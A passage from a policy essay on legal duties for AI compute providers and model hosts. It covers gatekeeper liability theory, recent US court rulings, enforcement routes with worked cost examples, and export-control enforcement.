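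The larger difference is that the DNA supplier also checks the buyer. It can fill a vaccine laboratory's order and refuse an order for the same sequence from a stranger with a post office box. A model host that lets people download without an account can't distinguish between them, so it has to give the file to everyone or to no one. Its mistakes therefore do more harm, whether it shares a file it should have withheld or withholds one it should have shared.

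The analogy is also weaker because models can be copied. A DNA order produces one tube, and the next customer has to place a new order and pass the checks too. One person can download a model and give identical copies to a million others who never have any contact with the host. The closest equivalent in biology is a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory. But someone has to manufacture and deliver each synthesiser, and the new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. The user of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards in minutes.

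For a host that only stores files, the best model is the online marketplace in the EU's explosives rules. Both connect suppliers with people who want what they supply, and neither can realistically question every visitor. The rules call for marketplaces to inform their users, look for warning signs such as unusual purchases, report them and help others carry out checks. A host might look instead for file names that advertise undressing, accounts that keep re-uploading deleted models, or a sudden rush of downloads after a link appears on an abuse forum. A marketplace that acts reasonably isn't liable for what it misses, so it has less reason to delete everything doubtful.

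A licence like the one for chemicals could also be used for AI models. If a public authority approved researchers to download a particularly dangerous biology model, the host would only have to check the approval, as a shop checks a licence, without judging anyone's purpose. This would work only for models that had never been openly available, because people without a licence could get copies of the others elsewhere.

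**DNA synthesis** is the better match when a host runs the model on its own machines. The host produces one result per request, just as a DNA supplier makes one molecule to order. It can check each request and result, require an account for the riskiest tools, and refuse one visitor while serving another. A visitor who only receives an image can't copy the model that made it. Hugging Face is therefore much like a DNA supplier when it runs an image-editing Space, and more like a marketplace when it stores the same model for download.

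## How a duty could be enforced

Checking customers costs suppliers money and sometimes loses them a sale, so some would skip the checks unless a regulator could fine them or a victim could sue them. The penalty would need to be large enough to change what suppliers do, but one that is too harsh could make them turn away harmless customers.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold someone liable for misconduct they didn't commit but could have disrupted by withholding their help. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, extends the theory to internet companies and lists Kraakman's four conditions for such a duty:

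1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent the misconduct.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Some AI misuse clearly meets the first condition. Someone planning a biological attack may not fear prison, and someone making sexual images of strangers may live in a country that won't investigate. But a company that rents 10,000 chips usually has an address and money, so the authorities can often punish it directly. Compute providers therefore know most about the customers the state can most easily punish without the providers' help. Code hosts have many anonymous users whom the state can't easily punish, but the hosts know little about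 those users either.

Suppliers already have some reasons to act. Cloud providers lose money to stolen payment cards, and Civitai gave in to pressure from its payment processors. These incentives are weak when a customer is large and pays on time, or when a harmful model attracts no publicity.

How reliably a compute provider can prevent a dangerous use depends mostly on the size of the job. A customer refused a 10²⁶ FLOP training run has few other providers to turn to, while someone who needs one chip has many. A hosting platform can reliably block access to a file only until people have copied it. Zittrain describes a similar problem with Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the Supreme Court in 2005. The ruling had no practical effect on the spread of file-sharing software, because newer programs often had no central site for a court to shut down.

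The difficulty of detection depends on what the law requires suppliers to look for. A provider can easily count chip-hours, and a host can easily search for file names that mention undressing, but neither can easily find out whether a protein model designs toxins.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties. He distinguished three roles for a gatekeeper. A whistleblower reports misconduct it notices. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, such as a name on a list. A chaperone knows a client well enough to judge and influence what the client does. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, compute providers would act only as whistleblowers and bouncers, whereas a general duty to stop dangerous AI would require them to act as chaperones. Accountants can be chaperones because they learn their clients' business over a long relationship, but a cloud company that never sees its customers'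 code would struggle to do the same.

A duty that meets all four conditions may still not be the best policy. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to the liability of those directly responsible deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives. Advocates of supplier duties would therefore have to show that these duties add enough to developer liability, such as Weil's proposal, to justify their cost.

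### Suing a supplier under existing law

Without a new law, a victim would usually have to argue that the supplier helped the wrongdoer. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make that difficult.

The first case arose from an Islamic State attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. A victim's relatives sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that covers anyone who aids a terrorist attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The relatives said the companies had knowingly let the group use their sites and had recommended its posts to other users. They also alleged that Google had approved some of the group's videos for advertising and shared the revenue.

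In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided and abetted an ISIS attack by letting the group use their platforms. It reasoned that the law doesn't generally hold people liable for failing to act unless they have a separate duty to act. Otherwise, ordinary merchants could be liable for any misuse of their goods, and postal workers for the contents of the letters they deliver.

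The Court contrasted the case with *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a man during a break-in. His partner, Linda Hamilton, wasn't there and apparently didn't know about the killing. But she had kept the accounts of the burglary business, taken buyers' cheques in her own name and falsified her tax returns, so she was liable for the death. Courts weigh how much someone helped against how much they knew. If the help was slight, the victim needs stronger evidence that the helper meant to take part.

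A compute provider that rents chips to a stranger on its usual terms is much like an ordinary merchant. It would be more like Hamilton if it learned that the customer was building hacking tools for a criminal gang and then showed the customer how to pass identity checks under a false company name. Large contracts fall somewhere in between, because the provider may design the cluster specially for the customer, which is substantial help but doesn't show that the provider knew of a crime.

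In a later passage of the opinion, reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court adds that the relatives' claims "might have more purchase" if the companies had broken an independent duty. A law requiring suppliers to check customers might create such a duty, though courts would also ask whether Congress meant to let victims sue over a breach. The decision may not settle cases about other kinds of harm. *Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities* quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's description of *Taamneh* as "narrow in important respects".

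The second decision, *Cox v. Sony*, concerned music piracy. Cox, an internet provider, had received notice of more than 160,000 alleged infringements by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but the record companies said this wasn't enough, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

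On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox, holding that a company isn't liable just for knowing that some customers will infringe copyright. The record companies would have had to show that Cox encouraged the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement" (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that appeals courts had for over 50 years used a looser test, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

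Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new test. She pointed out that it wouldn't make an internet provider liable even if a customer said they wanted the connection for piracy. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) accept this but defend the test, because the power company and the shop that sells the cable wouldn't be liable either. They think the decision is less clear for sites that store files. Before *Cox*, a site that ignored a notice about a specific file could be liable, but it may now argue that it knew about the infringement without intending it.

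Both decisions interpret particular laws, and neither case involved AI. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* discusses how the ruling could affect generative AI services, but that is a lawyer's prediction. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on AI agents concerned who "accesses" a computer under the hacking law, so it doesn't settle what a supplier owes a victim. If courts applied the *Cox* test to AI misuse, a general-purpose cloud provider would almost certainly not be liable. An app advertised for undressing actresses would look tailored to abuse, although its host could still argue that somebody else built it.

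### Four ways to enforce a duty

Legislators could change this position in several ways, which differ in who has to prove what.

| Route | What must someone prove? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Rules backed by fines or loss of a licence | The regulator proves that the supplier broke a rule, even if nobody was hurt | Do the required checks and keep evidence of them |
| Negligence | The victim proves that the supplier was careless and that proper care would have prevented the harm | Follow common industry practice and contest the cause of the harm |
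| Strict liability | The victim proves that the supplier's service caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless | Buy precautions that save more than they cost, raise prices and refuse risky customers |
| Safe harbour | The supplier proves that it met the standard | Meet the standard and do little more |

Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that a compute provider's customers will cause $10 billion of harm. The provider could spend $200,000 a year on screening that would prevent 30% of such cases. The expected saving is:

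**0.30 × 1/10,000 × $10 billion = $300,000**

Screening is worth buying, because it saves society $100,000 more than it costs. Under **strict liability**, a provider that could pay for the whole disaster would buy it. But a provider with only $1 billion to lose would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damages, so its own expected saving is much smaller:

**0.30 × 1/10,000 × $1 billion = $30,000**

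A provider would save $170,000 by not screening. Screening would pay for itself only if the provider had about $6.7 billion to lose, and many small GPU clouds have far less. Compulsory insurance, which Weil proposes for developers, would help if insurers charged less to providers that screened.

**Negligence** sets a standard of care, which seems to avoid this problem. American courts sometimes call a company careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, and here screening costs $200,000 and would be expected to prevent $300,000 in harm. But the victim must usually also show that screening would more likely than not have prevented this particular attack. The claim will probably fail if the only evidence is that screening prevents 30% of attacks. It would be stronger with specific evidence, such as that the attacker used the name of a company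 that didn't exist. Even if the claim succeeds, a provider with $1 billion can't pay $10 billion in damages.

The House version of the Remote Access Security Act covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The phrase describes a foreign person's access to controlled items, so it isn't clear whether the bill would cover a cloud company's own carelessness. BIS would have to decide that when it wrote the rules.

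With **rules backed by fines**, the regulator can act without waiting for a disaster. If it inspected one provider in five each year, a fine of a little over $850,000 for failing to screen would outweigh the $170,000 a provider saves by not screening. A provider with $1 billion could easily pay that fine. But the regulator has to know which checks work. If screening prevented only 10% of cases, it would save $100,000, and the rule would make every such provider waste another $100,000 a year.

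A **safe harbour** gives suppliers a larger reward for taking precautions. If the law made providers strictly liable unless they screened, a provider that screened would escape all its expected liability, including liability for the 70% of cases that screening doesn't prevent. Screening would then be worthwhile for any provider with more than $2 billion to lose, instead of $6.7 billion. But victims in that 70% of cases would get nothing from the provider, and the provider would have little reason to improve its checks.

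A safe harbour is worth little if suppliers aren't liable in the first place. US copyright law lets companies qualify for protection partly by acting against repeat infringers, but after *Cox* an internet provider that doesn't qualify will seldom be liable anyway. Nixon Peabody (2026) warns that this may weaken providers' incentive to enforce their policies. According to the Harvard Law School Forum article, immunity for gatekeepers can weaken existing deterrents, but without immunity a new standard may just be an extra burden.

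### When refusing a customer is too easy

A strictly liable supplier may also refuse customers it should serve. Suppose a university group rents chips to design vaccines. The provider earns a profit of $5,000 a year from the group, whose work is worth $1 million a year to patients. There is a one in a million chance that someone will misuse the group's account and cause $10 billion of harm, so a provider that could pay the full damages faces an expected liability of $10,000. Because that is twice its profit, the provider closes the account, and society loses $1 million of research to avoid $10,000 of expected harm.

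The provider would bear all the harm but receive only a tiny part of the benefit. It could charge the group another $10,000, but the group may not have the money, since patients don't pay the group for the benefits they receive. Zittrain cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani that strict liability would make online gatekeepers block too much.

A provider with only $1 billion to lose would face an expected liability of $1,000, so it would accept the group, and more dangerous customers too. Strict liability could therefore move doubtful customers from the richest providers to the ones least able to compensate a victim.

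Suppliers may also avoid liability by looking less closely. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as a publisher because it screened its users' messages. That made Prodigy easier to sue than CompuServe, which another court believed did no screening. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might respond by screening less. Section 230 later removed the legal risk of screening for American websites, but a new duty could bring it back if it punished suppliers for failing to act on what they found while excusing those that never looked.

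### How export controls have worked

The regulator in the first route needs enough staff to find violations and enough power to punish them. BIS can fine a company twice the value of an illegal transaction and bar it from dealing in American technology, and prosecutors can seek prison sentences. For many civil violations, BIS doesn't have to prove that the exporter knew it was breaking the law. Its November 2026 rule is harder to enforce because it depends on what a company knows about its customers, though ignoring warning signs is no defence.

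In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS said this was more than twice the profit on the sales. A fine of exactly twice the profit would deter a company only if it thought it had at least an even chance of being caught. In 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Both companies were well known and based in the US, yet both penalties came years after the sales began, while a fine-tuning job can finish in three days.

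A duty is harder to enforce against foreign companies. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can fine them itself, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition through the Justice Department. Tracing chips through a foreign company's records may also require help from its government. In 2023 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region where many data centres now rent chips to Chinese customers.

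Avellar and Grunewald attribute many of BIS's difficulties to a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this wouldn't fully close the gap. They therefore favour methods in which companies and private auditors do much of the checking. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on companies that enforce the law against other companies, also describes this as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

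The government can act much faster by writing to one company. A Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026 suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models only days after their release. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. The National Law Review points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

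A similar private letter stopped Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China in April 2025, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. Sales resumed that July, again without a public document. Letters like these could stop a dangerous computing job before it finished. But an unpublished order doesn't show other suppliers what the government considers dangerous, and customers who lose access may not know whom to ask for a review.

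### A design built from existing proposals

A duty for compute providers could start with Egan and Heim's proposal for a size threshold, with identity checks and records for customers above it. The government could also publish a short list of warning signs, such as a stolen identity, for smaller accounts.

If a large customer's answers didn't make sense, the provider would send a report to one named authority. In the US, this could be an office within the Commerce Department, which already runs export controls. The authority would need enough staff to answer within days, because an unread report makes work for the provider without any benefit. It should also publish how many reports it receives each year and how many prove useful, so that Congress can see whether providers are reporting too much.

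Someone then has to check that the provider complies. Avellar and Grunewald describe **audits** in which accredited outsiders confirm that an exporter followed BIS guidance when checking its customers. They rate these audits moderately effective and not invasive, since the auditor looks at paperwork. The same approach could work for cloud providers. BIS already requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so the idea wouldn't be entirely new to the industry. However, an auditor whom the provider chooses and pays may be reluctant to find fault. The authority could reduce that problem by assigning auditors itself.

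A refused customer needs a quick **appeal**. The provider could give a reason from a published list, and the authority could decide within, say, two weeks. In the meantime, the provider would store the customer's data and any half-trained model so that the customer could resume work if the appeal succeeded. Providers would stop a running job themselves only in an emergency, such as Heim and colleagues' example of an AI system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm.

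Providers would also need **protection for good-faith reports**, like the American rule that stops customers from suing banks for reporting them. Without it, a provider might not report a suspicious customer that has good lawyers. The protection shouldn't cover reports the provider knew were false, particularly if the customer was a competitor.

The last part is **mutual recognition**, under which countries accept each other's checks. A Japanese cloud provider that passed inspection by Japan's regulator would count as compliant in the US, and vice versa. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. They add that an international system would have to address other governments' concerns about privacy and about who oversees data centres on their territory. Mutual recognition would let those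 governments keep customer records at home. But a country competing for data centres might inspect them leniently, so the others would need a way to withdraw recognition.

These duties would overlap with those of developers and hosts. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, which concerns corporate fraud, notes that lawyers, bankers and accountants often work on the same deal and depend on one another. AI suppliers would be in a similar position. A cloud provider might skip a check because it assumed the developer had done it, so the law should specify which company is responsible for each check.

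### Matching the route to the supplier

Rules backed by fines work best for large compute customers, because an inspector can easily check whether a provider identified a customer and kept the records. It would be much harder for a court to decide, after a disaster, what the provider should have guessed from a power reading. A provider that passed its audits could be protected from lawsuits over harm it didn't know about. For small accounts, the existing law on aiding wrongdoers and a duty to respond to specific warnings are probably enough.

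A conditional safe harbour is a better fit for hosts that only store files. They would keep their protection from liability as long as they acted on precise complaints and looked for obvious signs of abuse. The EU's Digital Services Act already works partly this way. In the US, Section 230 gives hosts most of this protection without conditions, so Congress would have to make part of it conditional, which many defenders of open platforms would oppose.

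Negligence lawsuits could enforce a duty on a host that runs an image generator on its own machines. If ordinary filters blocked 90% of requests to undress people, a victim could plausibly show that a filter would have stopped the image. The damages would also usually be small enough for the host to pay. Neither is true of a biological attack by someone who downloaded a model months earlier.

Critics would still object that any threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers misses small biology models. Advocates disagree about whether a provider should ever suspend a customer without an order from the authority. The biggest unknown is how much harm screening prevents. If it stopped 3% of cases in the example instead of 30%, it would save society $30,000 a year at a cost of $200,000, so a law forcing suppliers to buy it would do more harm than good.
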